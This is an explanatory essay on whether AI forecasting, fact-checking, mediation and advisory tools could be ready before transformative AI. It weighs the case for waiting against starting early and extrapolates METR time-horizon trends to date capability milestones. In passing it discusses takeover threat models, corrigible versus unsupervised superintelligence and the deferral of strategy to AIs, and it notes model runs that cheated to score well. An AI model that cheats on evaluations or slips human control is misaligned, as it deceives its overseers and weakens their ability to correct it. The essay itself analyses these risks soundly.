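# Would AI tools for understanding and deciding arrive in time if they came only after transformative AI?

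## What are these tools, and what would they have to arrive before?

Epistemic tools are AI systems that help people reach true beliefs, for example by forecasting events, checking claims or reviewing evidence. Decision-support tools help people choose by comparing options, modeling scenarios or mediating between parties who disagree. Simple versions of both exist. A small group of researchers and company founders thinks that much better versions could help governments, AI companies and the public make fewer mistakes as very powerful AI arrives. Since 2024 they have also debated the timing. Progress in AI improves the tools, but it also brings on the hard decisions people would want them for. If good tools came into use only after AI had transformed the world, people might already have made many of those decisions.

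### Four tools

In Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, the text of an October 2025 talk, Andreas Stuhlmüller imagines asking an AI system what would happen if California tried to secede from the United States. Stuhlmüller is chief executive of Elicit, whose software helps people search and interpret scientific papers. The system would turn the question into a few precise versions, check them with the user, and return forecasts along with conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that hold only if some earlier event happens. Some scenarios end in federal concessions, and in most, an illustrative "maybe 80%", California stays in the union.

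*Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, uses nineteen short designs to describe how such tools could work. The forecasting tool, in the instalment on strategic awareness, works in three stages. Software first looks for wordings of the question precise enough that someone could later tell whether the event had happened. A model tuned for forecasting then gathers comparable past cases, searches for other relevant facts and produces probabilities. The last stage translates the result for the user and points out where the precise question differs from what the user probably meant. A companion tool simulates a whole scenario hundreds of times, with language models playing the main actors and another model, the "game master", deciding what their moves lead to.

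People can score forecasts once they resolve, but nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and any bias in the game master affects everything that follows. Even in forecasting, Forethought warned that past cases help least with some of the most important questions, though it judged existing systems comparable to strong human performers.

Stuhlmüller's other favourite is a reliability record beside each speaker on a social media platform. A reader would see, for instance, that across 300 checked claims someone is truthful overall but tends to overhype particular AI developments. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes how to produce such a record. Software collects a person's public statements, sorts a sample into factual claims, predictions and promises, and compares them with primary sources, later events and what the person did. Each assessment might cost from a few cents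 to hundreds of dollars, depending on its depth. In *Some tools for collective epistemics*, Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut (2026) hope that records like this would reward honesty. Controversial subjects are harder to handle, and Forethought's best guess is to let users name the sources they trust or to mark the claim as disputed. If users choose their sources, two readers who trust different ones would see different records, and the tool would not settle their disagreement.

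AI mediators are a kind of decision support for groups that would normally argue until the loudest voices prevailed. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a system for groups of 3 to 300 people. It interviews all the members in parallel, briefly and in private, maps where they agree and disagree, and works out whose input is most likely to change that map. It then proposes statements and revises them until one has broad support. The Habermas Machine, a 2024 system, already did a version of this, and its participants benefited. Negotiation is harder. Each side would have its own AI delegate, and a neutral system would hear both sides' secrets without passing them on. Impossibility theorems imply that a party will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, and Forethought concedes that nobody can yet provide the security that high-stakes talks need.

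The last case is an adviser that warns of likely mistakes, which Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) calls a guardian angel. It runs on top of a person's mail, chat and documents, and watches for legal, financial or personal pitfalls and for signs of fatigue or hurry. It responds in proportion, usually with nothing, sometimes with a faint visual cue, and occasionally with an explicit warning. A related tool, the "deep briefing", compiles a decision paper in moments that would take a team of analysts days. Mistaken interruptions are annoying, so demand may stay low until the adviser is very reliable. Forethought also says of a similar coaching tool that the people who would gain most may be among the least likely to adopt it, and is particularly worried about decision-makers in governments and AI laboratories.

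### The decisions

One decision is whether to slow AI development. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI progress, published *AI 2040*, a recommendation in the form of a story. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, by ten years. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the reasoning as being that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. The plan centres on a verified deal between the two countries that bans runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI does most AI research and so speeds up its own improvement. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discusses how the countries might reach this deal in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

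An official weighing that proposal would want to know how likely a disaster is with and without the deal, whether the rival state would cheat, and whether inspectors would notice. Conditional forecasts address the first question. For the other two, Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests automated negotiation and AI arms inspectors that both sides could trust to see sensitive information without leaking it.

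A company that has just trained a more capable model must decide whether to trust it. Lukas Finnveden argued in Forethought's *Project ideas* (January 2024) that most of the existential risk from misaligned AI (AI whose goals are not the ones its developers wanted) comes from people underestimating a danger that turns out to be real. If so, excellent and trusted advice about that danger would be very valuable. Finnveden's own probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if people were going to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk, according to a rough estimate in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (August 2024).

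That is one person's estimate, and it assumes that ignorance is the main problem. A better forecast does little for a company that understands the danger but keeps going because a competitor will do so anyway. The company needs a way to stop together with the competitor, which is a reason to count mediators and treaty monitors among the tools as well as forecasters.

### The milestones

"Transformative AI" is a loose term for AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and writers set the threshold differently. Finnveden's August essay, for instance, discusses AI that could automate almost all economically relevant tasks. Four narrower milestones make the order of events easier to discuss.

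The earliest milestone is the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places it at the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Because the test compares losing all the engineers with losing the AI, a company could pass it while human engineers are still better at some coding tasks.

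Coding is only part of AI research. Someone also has to choose directions, pick experiments and learn from the results, a skill that the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls research taste. Automated AI research is the milestone at which AI can do this as well, and Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, gives it a numerical test: if the leading AI company fired its entire technical staff, its rate of progress would fall by less than 25%. Cotra admits that the threshold is arbitrary and sets it on a longer scale with three marks:

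- **Adequacy:** AI can make some progress with no humans at all, however slowly. Farming has never got this far, since without people the tractors would simply stand in the fields.
- **Parity:** removing the AIs would slow the work more than removing the humans. Cotra's 25% test lies somewhat beyond this mark.
- **Supremacy:** removing the humans would speed the work up, as it already does in chess.

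Cotra notes that when forecasts run to only a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median time to arrival. AI may also reach adequacy without anyone noticing, because no company would hand its research to AI systems that could barely manage it. Anyone who plans to start work on the tools "when AI gets there" would need a clearer signal than adequacy.

The next milestone is top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasting, mediating and advising are cognitive tasks, so AI at this stage is very probably good enough to power every tool described above, and it may reach that point much earlier. The last milestone is superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project defines "much better" as a gap twice as large as the one between the median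 professional and the best humans. The group calls its conversion from research ability to general ability very rough, so the order of the later milestones is uncertain.

### How the question arose

In a January 2024 essay, Finnveden wrote that one of the best reasons to leave hard questions about advanced AI alone today is that AI can help answer them later (the deferral argument). But Finnveden thought it unclear whether AI would learn to analyse the problems before or after it gained the abilities that cause them. The essay also gave a reason for haste that doesn't depend on AI's capabilities. People may agree that a method is reliable before they know what conclusions it will produce, but once those conclusions contradict their opinions, they have a motive to deny that the method works.

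In August, Finnveden split the race into "understanding", such as forecasting, policy and geopolitical strategy, and "building", such as coding, AI research and robotics. Builders usually get better feedback from the world. Finnveden hoped to push understanding ahead of building, but expected much of the work on short-run improvements to stop mattering within a couple of years, because greater computing power would overtake it or richer companies would do it better.

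Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt then asked, in a March 2025 Forethought paper, how much anyone could shift the dates. They argued that markets supply valuable products fairly soon after they become possible, so nobody should expect to bring an important application forward by decades. Commercially obvious products might be brought forward by weeks or a few months, and neglected ones by many months or even years. They argued that even a small shift could matter if it put a protective capability ahead of the dangerous one it protects against. They also treated adoption as a separate delay, which better interfaces, a trusted brand or a well-prepared institution could shorten.

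In a talk that October, Stuhlmüller asked whether AI will make us "wise enough fast enough". The talk gives a tentative guess of 6 to 12 months between AI speeding up its own research and superintelligence. It treats building the tools and getting people to use them as separate problems, and suggests that help with adoption might matter most. Stuhlmüller did not claim to know the answer, and invited the audience to argue that the tools would appear on their own as AI improved.

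Forethought's designs, published between December 2025 and February 2026, shifted the discussion from when these tools should arrive to what they should be. Several still discuss timing, and recommend building components and a track record now for ones that people will use only once the tools are very good.

These writers agree on a great deal, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. They did not reach their views independently. Stuhlmüller thanks Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden for feedback, and Forethought thanks Finnveden and Stuhlmüller in its series. Elicit also sells a tool of this kind.

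### What "in time" means

Put together, their points come down to a sum. A tool arrives in time for a decision if

*date when AI is capable enough + time to build the tool + adoption lag* falls before *the date of the decision*.

The adoption lag is the time between a tool working and the relevant people relying on it. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI becomes good enough to mediate between governments in January of year one, developers need six months to build a product, and foreign ministries need another two years to rely on it. The mediator is then in use in July of year three, too late for a treaty conference in the spring of year two. Suppose instead that a team had built the interface in advance and spent the preceding years settling small disputes with a weaker model. If that cuts the building time to one month and the adoption lag to one year, the mediator is in use in February of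 year two, just before the conference, even though AI became capable on the same date.

General AI progress largely sets each tool's capability date, but the dates differ because a guardian angel must be far more reliable than a meeting facilitator before anyone wants it. Building time should shrink as AI writes more software. Some of the adoption lag can't be shortened by any amount of computing. For example, a system that forecasts events a year ahead needs a year before anyone can score its first answers. Developers can avoid part of this wait by testing a model on past events that its training data did not include, as Finnveden recommended in both 2024 essays, but it is unclear whether a minister would accept such a test in place of a live record. Tools also differ in how many users they need. A briefing tool could work with a few dozen officials, while a reliability record changes public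 speakers' incentives only if a large audience looks at it.

The decision date can also move. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) assumes in its forecasts that progress is as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. A race could force decisions early, and an agreement like the one in *AI 2040* would push many of them back by years. So the deadlines depend on one another. If governments chose to slow down without the help of these tools, tools that arrived too late for that choice could still be in time for many later ones.

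## Why not wait for advanced AI and use it then?

The deferral argument is that it is too early to work on these tools because advanced AI will do the work better and more cheaply. Its two parts, a dilemma about superintelligence and a point about cost, could each be right without the other.

### The dilemma

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse respond to the argument that alignment is the only thing worth preparing for now. According to this argument, a misaligned superintelligence would take over, however good anyone's fact-checkers were, while people could hand an aligned one all their remaining problems.

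Some writers hold a version of this view. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a superintelligence would answer fundamental questions in science and philosophy better than today's thinkers, so people could postpone some philosophy until one exists. A commenter on the blog essay *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* goes further, arguing that if developers can give an autonomous superintelligence adequate values, it will probably solve the other problems, and that if it is badly misaligned, nobody will be able to do anything about them.

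A comment under *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, by the same essayist, gives a longer defence. The commenter argues that a corrigible superintelligence, meaning one that obeys its operators and lets them change its goals, would lose a conflict with a rival that acts on its owners' values unsupervised, because it has to keep checking with people. Its owners would therefore replace it with an unsupervised one. Eventually a single system would be in charge, or several would merge their goals in a bargain. If that system is aligned, it would do what its owners would want if they knew all the facts, so if they care about animals, unemployment or abuse of power, it would deal with those too. People would still have to settle whose values go in. The commenter compares this to a very high-stakes version of getting the right president elected, and accepts that it may be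 hard enough to require a pause in AI development.

The essayist found these steps reasonable but objected to the conclusion, arguing that power-hungry people win struggles for absolute power and that the chance of good people winning this one is basically zero. There is no evidence for a figure that low, but the objection doesn't depend on it, because the commenter's argument promises good results only to the owners and leaves everyone else relying on their goodwill. *Alignment is not all you need* also raises the economic concern that whoever controls AI that works better than humans in most fields essentially controls the world's productive capacity.

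"Aligned" can mean that an AI does what its owners want, or that it works out what is right and does that. In the first sense, an aligned superintelligence might leave most people's problems unsolved. In the second, the dilemma misses a case, because an unaligned AI could obey its owners, never take over, and still do great harm on their orders. The essayist made this distinction in reply to the first commenter, and added that almost nobody is working on the second kind of alignment. Another commenter doubted that superintelligence would be good at philosophy, even if it surpassed people at everything else.

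*Pausing AI* also argues that people would have to finish some of the work first, however they built the system. If its values are fixed permanently, people would need to answer the moral questions before building it. If it is corrigible, the first person to control it could use it to take over the world, so people would need to find a way to prevent that beforehand.

The dilemma also has a gap in the case where the AI is misaligned. Other preparation is useless after a misaligned AI takes over, but good advice from epistemic tools might have stopped people from building that AI. People would need this advice before the first superintelligence exists, so they couldn't get it from a superintelligence. Finnveden's estimate of how much well-calibrated beliefs would lower the risk of a takeover concerns this kind of advice.

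A defender of waiting can reply that weaker AI, available earlier, could give the advice. The safety research group Redwood Research takes a similar position. Its *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026) lists almost complete deference to AIs as one of the main strategies for handling AI risk. AIs would develop their own aligned successors, manage outside risks and make the strategic decisions. Under this plan, people should hand over to AI when it is only a little above the minimum ability needed to automate strategy, safety research and its implementation. Ajeya Cotra's plan to use AI labour for protection during the window is related.

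This version of deferral avoids most of the objections about superintelligence, but it works only if AI becomes good at strategy while its advice can still make a difference. *We won't solve post-alignment problems* predicts that, by default, an intelligence explosion will begin before anyone has solved the philosophical problems, because AI will be worse at philosophy than at AI research. Finnveden was unsure of the order. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests starting with research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods, and using the results to help automate the rest. Strategic advice often can't be checked in either way, so it may be among the last things people can safely hand over to AI.

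### What waiting saves

The economic part of the argument is sometimes plainly right. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of drug discovery. If AI is about to speed it up dramatically, people who search for drug candidates by hand make a difference only until the AI arrives, because its results will then far exceed theirs. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect late in the technological explosion, but they would like at least a few people to develop expertise in it.

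Building a fact-checking system by hand in 2026 could be a similar waste. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, by Roodman and Bye (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, tracks how the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill changed over three years. The cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. The decline was faster in mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than in game-based puzzles (7- to 10-fold). It also slows with time, from 75-fold a year when a score is first reached to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition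 and better technology bring the price down.

A half-joking paper by astronomers in Arizona shows how to turn a rate like this into a waiting time. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), considered a computation that would take *N* months on the best machine a fixed budget can buy today. Let *τ* be the number of months in which the speed that budget buys grows by a factor of *e*, about 2.7. Someone who waits *s* months, buys a new machine and then starts will finish after

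*s + N·e^(−s/τ)* months.

This total is smallest when *s = τ·ln(N/τ)*. If the job is shorter than *τ*, it is best to start at once. Under Moore's law, with computing power at a given price doubling every 18 months, *τ* is 26 months. If the cost fell 13-fold each year, *τ* would be only 4.7 months. It would then be best to wait nearly eight months before starting a job that would take two years at today's prices, and the job would be finished a little more than twelve months from now.

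The answer depends heavily on how price is measured. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index from about 21,000 posted prices for AI services, adjusted for model quality. The index roughly halved each year over 2025 and 2026. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' use of tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) grew faster than the price per token fell. If the price per task stays flat, waiting gains nothing. If prices instead halve each year, the two-year job should start in about six months, and will finish little more than a month sooner than if it started today.

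The figures differ partly because they measure different things. Roodman and Bye hold the score fixed and look for the cheapest model that reaches it, so a developer content with last year's quality might see similar savings, while one who keeps switching to the newest reasoning models might save nothing. Neither measure is very reliable. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, and Zhu's yearly rate changes by about two-thirds if one excludes benchmarks flagged because their questions may have been in the models' training data.

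The formula also assumes that the whole job gets cheaper, that it has no deadline, and that a half-finished job is worth nothing. None of these assumptions holds for a government tool. Falling prices do little to shorten the adoption lag, and they will not change the date of the treaty conference.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can adopt AI fully now, run a small pilot, or wait, and treats building and learning separately. The company's gain from using AI is *A·k·m*, where *A* is the importance of the task, *k* is the company's skill in using AI, and *m* is the quality of the AI on the market. A company that waits gets a higher *m* for free, but its *k* stays the same. A pilot raises *k*, and is better than waiting exactly when the extra skill is expected to be worth more than the pilot costs. Since *k* multiplies *m*, better AI makes each unit of skill worth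 more, so faster progress strengthens the case for a pilot. Faster progress can also weaken the case for full adoption now, if a system installed today would capture little of the later improvement.

Tewari is an investor, and the model assumes that what people learn in a pilot carries over to later systems. If a ministry's experience with a 2026 forecasting tool were useless with its successor, the case for waiting would be stronger. If the experience does carry over, the economic argument supports starting small trials with officials now and leaving the polished product for later.

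In the August 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden expected computing power and richer companies to overtake much early work, and so looked for projects that would last. Two that seemed to qualify were running experiments on which sorts of argument help people reach the truth when answers are hard to verify, and having AI write and resolve many forecasting questions. *Academia x Industry* (2026), on research into computer chips, similarly advises researchers to work out which AI tools will appear anyway and focus on longer-term problems.

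### Work that cannot wait

Cheap AI labour cannot help with a problem that arrives before the AI that could solve it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine people using AI of intermediate ability to take complete control of a country or an AI company. A later superintelligence could not restore the balance of power, because those people would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before the danger of AI takeover, because they think AI could take over more easily with the help of willing humans who already have some power. They also think AI may be able to disrupt public reasoning before people can use AI to govern the disruption.

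This objection to waiting would be much weaker if good advisory AI came well before AI that could help with a coup. People can also sometimes delay a problem until advanced AI can help with it. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, so that superintelligence can help work out the rules. Somebody would still have to negotiate that agreement first.

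Some opportunities to address a problem close long before the problem arises. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and these could affect the size of drone armies much later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and noted that the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. In these cases, the date of superintelligence matters less than how hard the early rules are to change. An intelligence explosion might upset old treaties, which would reduce the value of having shaped them.

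Changing institutions and training people take years, and superintelligence would not necessarily speed up either. Countries have to negotiate treaties, politicians serve fixed terms, and a company can take months or years to replace its chief executive. Leaders also need background knowledge to make sense of what an AI adviser tells them, and may not acquire it fast enough once events speed up. The strength of this objection depends on forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Suppose a foreign ministry needs three years to train its staff. It can safely wait a while if the AI it is preparing for is ten years away, but it is already late if that AI is two years away.

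An agreement may also be possible only while nobody knows who will hold power. The United States and China could promise, before either has superintelligence, that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both countries should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of them. Once one country has won, it has no reason to sign. Similarly, almost everyone in a country might now support rules against a small group seizing the government, but the people who stood to gain from a seizure would resist those rules once they knew who they were.

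Such a deal would have to be made before the likely winner becomes clear, which could be years before superintelligence or only shortly before it. An AI mediator that became available after that would be too late, however capable it was. Even if a deal were made in time, the winner might break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it is very hard to make such commitments credible, and suggest that AI could help. For that, treaty-monitoring tools would have to work, and both governments would have to trust them, while neither side was clearly ahead.

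Finally, the people in charge may be unable to use good advice even when it exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025 that American and British civil servants working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models. Governments can partly fix this now by revising their procurement rules, agreeing confidentiality terms with AI companies and training staff. If changing the rules takes longer than improving the models, waiting for better models won't help these officials.

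Even with access to advanced AI, decision-makers might follow only the advice they already liked. Officials could consult impartial experts today, but MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that officials choose advisers largely for personal acquaintance, loyalty and shared ideology. Similarly, *We won't solve post-alignment problems* claims that almost all moral philosophers agree factory farming is wrong, yet it continues. This is a good objection to the idea that superintelligence will solve a problem by finding the answer, but a weaker argument for starting early. People who ignore experts out of loyalty might still ignore AI after years of practice with it, and only evidence on how officials take up such tools can show whether familiarity helps.

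### Earning trust beforehand

Finnveden's January 2024 essay for Forethought gives further reasons not to wait, which are about trust. Reputations take a long time to earn, so an institution that hopes to be trusted many years from now might need to start building a track record immediately. Whoever fills a niche first may also keep a semi-permanent advantage, which is welcome if their tool is good but harmful if it isn't (the problem of trust lock-in).

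An advanced AI might not need years to earn trust if people accept tests on past events in place of a live track record. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that trust earned on checkable questions could extend to more controversial ones. If so, the argument from reputation would apply mainly to the organisations that run the tools. A test can show that a model is accurate, but users also have to believe that the company behind it has not biased the answers, and a good score is little evidence of that.

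Finnveden's August essay also explains why people accept a method more readily before they know its results. People who sincerely hold an opinion expect a reliable method to support it, so they have little reason to object in advance. They might also say publicly that they trust the method, which could make it awkward to reject the results later. As with the deal between the two countries, the opportunity lasts only while people don't know the outcome. Where people can already guess the models' answers, the opportunity has partly gone, regardless of when superintelligence arrives. It is also uncertain how much an early endorsement is worth, since people can withdraw it.

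Finnveden's last worry is that people could lose the ability to recognise good advice. They will probably use AI assistants to filter what they read and hear. Some may ask the assistant to protect them from being persuaded of views they find reprehensible, including some that may be correct, and some communities may press their members to do the same. A better adviser that arrived later would have to get past those filters, and its users might no longer have the judgement to prefer it. Finnveden considers these arguments plausible but less solid than the case that good judgement matters. Finnveden finds it equally easy to imagine AI companies working continuously on forecasting and strategic advice or almost entirely on technical research, though this may only reflect ignorance about which will happen.

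## When do measured trends put the capability milestones?

Whether waiting would leave enough time depends on when AI reaches the capability milestones. The best-known way of estimating those dates from measurements comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task the model can complete, measured by how long a skilled human would need. According to Transformer's critique, *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project considered this the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

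### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure. METR begins with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose answers a program can check. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

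AI models then attempt the same tasks, six times each, with software that lets them use tools. Reviewers look for runs in which a model got a good score by cheating. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the task's length. In its simplest form the curve is

*p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)*

where *t* is the human time for the task, *p* is the model's chance of completing it, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date, on a vertical scale where every doubling takes up the same distance. If the leading models lie along a straight line, their horizons double at regular intervals, and the slope gives the doubling time.

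A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans about two hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can complete several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could divide them up.

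### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and the leading models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) described having found the arguments for very fast progress reasonably compelling, and having thought such progress might bring an eight-hour horizon by that August. GPT-5 came out that month and fell well short of eight hours. The post put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically, so progress had sped up without a very large jump.

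METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the task set, increasing it from 170 to 228 tasks and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time for horizons since 2019 stayed at seven months, but the recent trend became steeper. With the new tasks, horizons doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days with the old tasks, and every 89 days since 2024, compared with 109. Most of the models were the same in both calculations, but the new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR acknowledged that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

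Models soon became too capable for this task set as well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. From May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's results on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons doubled about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled humans who had tried the same tasks.

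### Extending the line

If the horizon is 27 hours in November 2026 and doubles every *d* months, it will reach *L* hours after

*d · log₂(L/27)* months.

A work-month (about 167 hours) is 2.6 doublings away, and a work-year (about 2,000 hours) is 6.2 doublings away. The dates below use METR's latest and original doubling times.

| Length of task | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
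|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | about September 2027 | mid-2028 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | autumn 2028 | mid-2030 |

The calculation assumes that the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate. METR defends the exponential curve because it fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and because horizon growth has shown no sign of levelling off. That is a good reason to expect a few more doublings but a weaker reason to expect six, since money, chips or training data could run short, governments could slow development, or AI could speed up its own research.

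The calculation also assumes that the old and new task sets are comparable, and they may not be. If Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February and horizons then doubled every 3.6 months, the best models should have reached nearly 70 hours by November. METR reported 27 hours. Either the February figure was too high, or the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks of the same length, or growth was slower than one doubling every 3.6 months. Steady exponential growth from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 gives a doubling time of 4.2 months. At that rate, horizons would reach a work-month in October 2027 and a work-year in early 2029.

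Ajeya Cotra's forecast ran into the same difficulty. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By March, after the Opus 4.6 result, that prediction seemed much too conservative. The November figure is close to it, but comes from a different set of tasks, so we can't tell from that figure whether Cotra was right to abandon the prediction.

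Even a perfect extrapolation would only show when AI could complete tasks of a given length, which is not how the milestones are defined. The Automated Coder milestone depends on whether a company would rather lose its software engineers or its AI. A model that completes half of all tidy, month-long programming tasks might or might not meet that standard, so the AI Futures Model needs an assumption about how time horizons translate into the ability to replace programmers. METR (2026), summarizing its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, called the model a substantial step up on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research and development.

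### Tidy tasks and real work

Critics most often object that METR's tasks are unlike most jobs, and METR largely agrees. It describes them as much cleaner than real work, which often involves other people and goals that no program can score. METR found in its 2025 paper that models did worse on messier tasks, and later work showed that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

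The people whose completion times set the task lengths also have no previous knowledge of the project, so METR compares them with new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who knew the code well might finish an eight-hour task much sooner. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

Companies might also train their models for the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only about 14 tasks in the original set covered the range from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and most were security puzzles or machine-learning exercises. METR's public documentation describes the candidate tasks, so a company could buy or generate similar exercises for training. METR keeps some tasks private, and its later sets are larger, but companies could still train on the same kinds of problem. This would give the model a real skill, though perhaps a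 narrower one than its time horizon suggests.

Models' results are much less impressive on tests of actual work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the group's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark performance. The tasks come from a single employer, and a model can improve a great deal without reaching a pass mark, so the result is better evidence of what models can do now than of how fast they are improving.

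Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the rate is wrong too, based on data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. Extrapolating METR's trend gave the best models of early September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

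The 26.7-hour figure comes from converting scores on Epoch AI's index into METR's units, not from a METR measurement. METR's highest figure in November was about the same length, but at the easier standard of 50% success, so the conversion probably accounts for part of the gap. When Naam compares the same models on both sides, the gap shrinks to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. Naam's critics also pointed out that some of the tasks in the company data may be impossible. If more than a fifth of them were, no model could reach 80% success.

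A gap of this size would still change the dates a great deal. At 80% success, going from 12 minutes in autumn 2026 to a work-month would take nearly ten doublings. That would take until late 2029 if each doubling took 3.6 months, and until mid-2032 if each took seven.

METR answers doubts about its choice of tasks with a follow-up study that found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the time horizons differed. If real work follows the same pattern, its messiness delays the milestones by a fixed amount. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than predicted between June and October, which suggests that the delay is growing. Four months at one company are too few to establish a trend, but publishing these figures regularly would help settle the disagreement.

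### How exact are the horizons?

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR's confidence interval at the time ran from under two hours to about 21 hours. With revised tasks, the estimate rose to 5 hours and 20 minutes and the upper limit fell to about 12 hours. METR called even these intervals very wide. It had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, so the evidence is weakest for the longest time horizons.

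*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how much such errors matter. METR's calculation treats each human time as exactly known and leaves out people who tried a task and failed. Someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six, so counting the failures makes tasks longer on average. This raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another could multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

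An error of a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, so it shifts every date in the table by about four months at the fast rate or eight at the slow one. The choice of rate matters more, since it moves the work-year milestone by nearly two years. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one bias that would affect the rate itself. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would look too short, and the error would grow as models improved.

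Success half the time is also a low standard. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% success but 25 minutes at 80%, a difference of about two and a half doublings. If that difference stayed the same, models would reach 80% success on each task length roughly nine months after 50% success at the fast rate, and 17 months after it at the slow rate.

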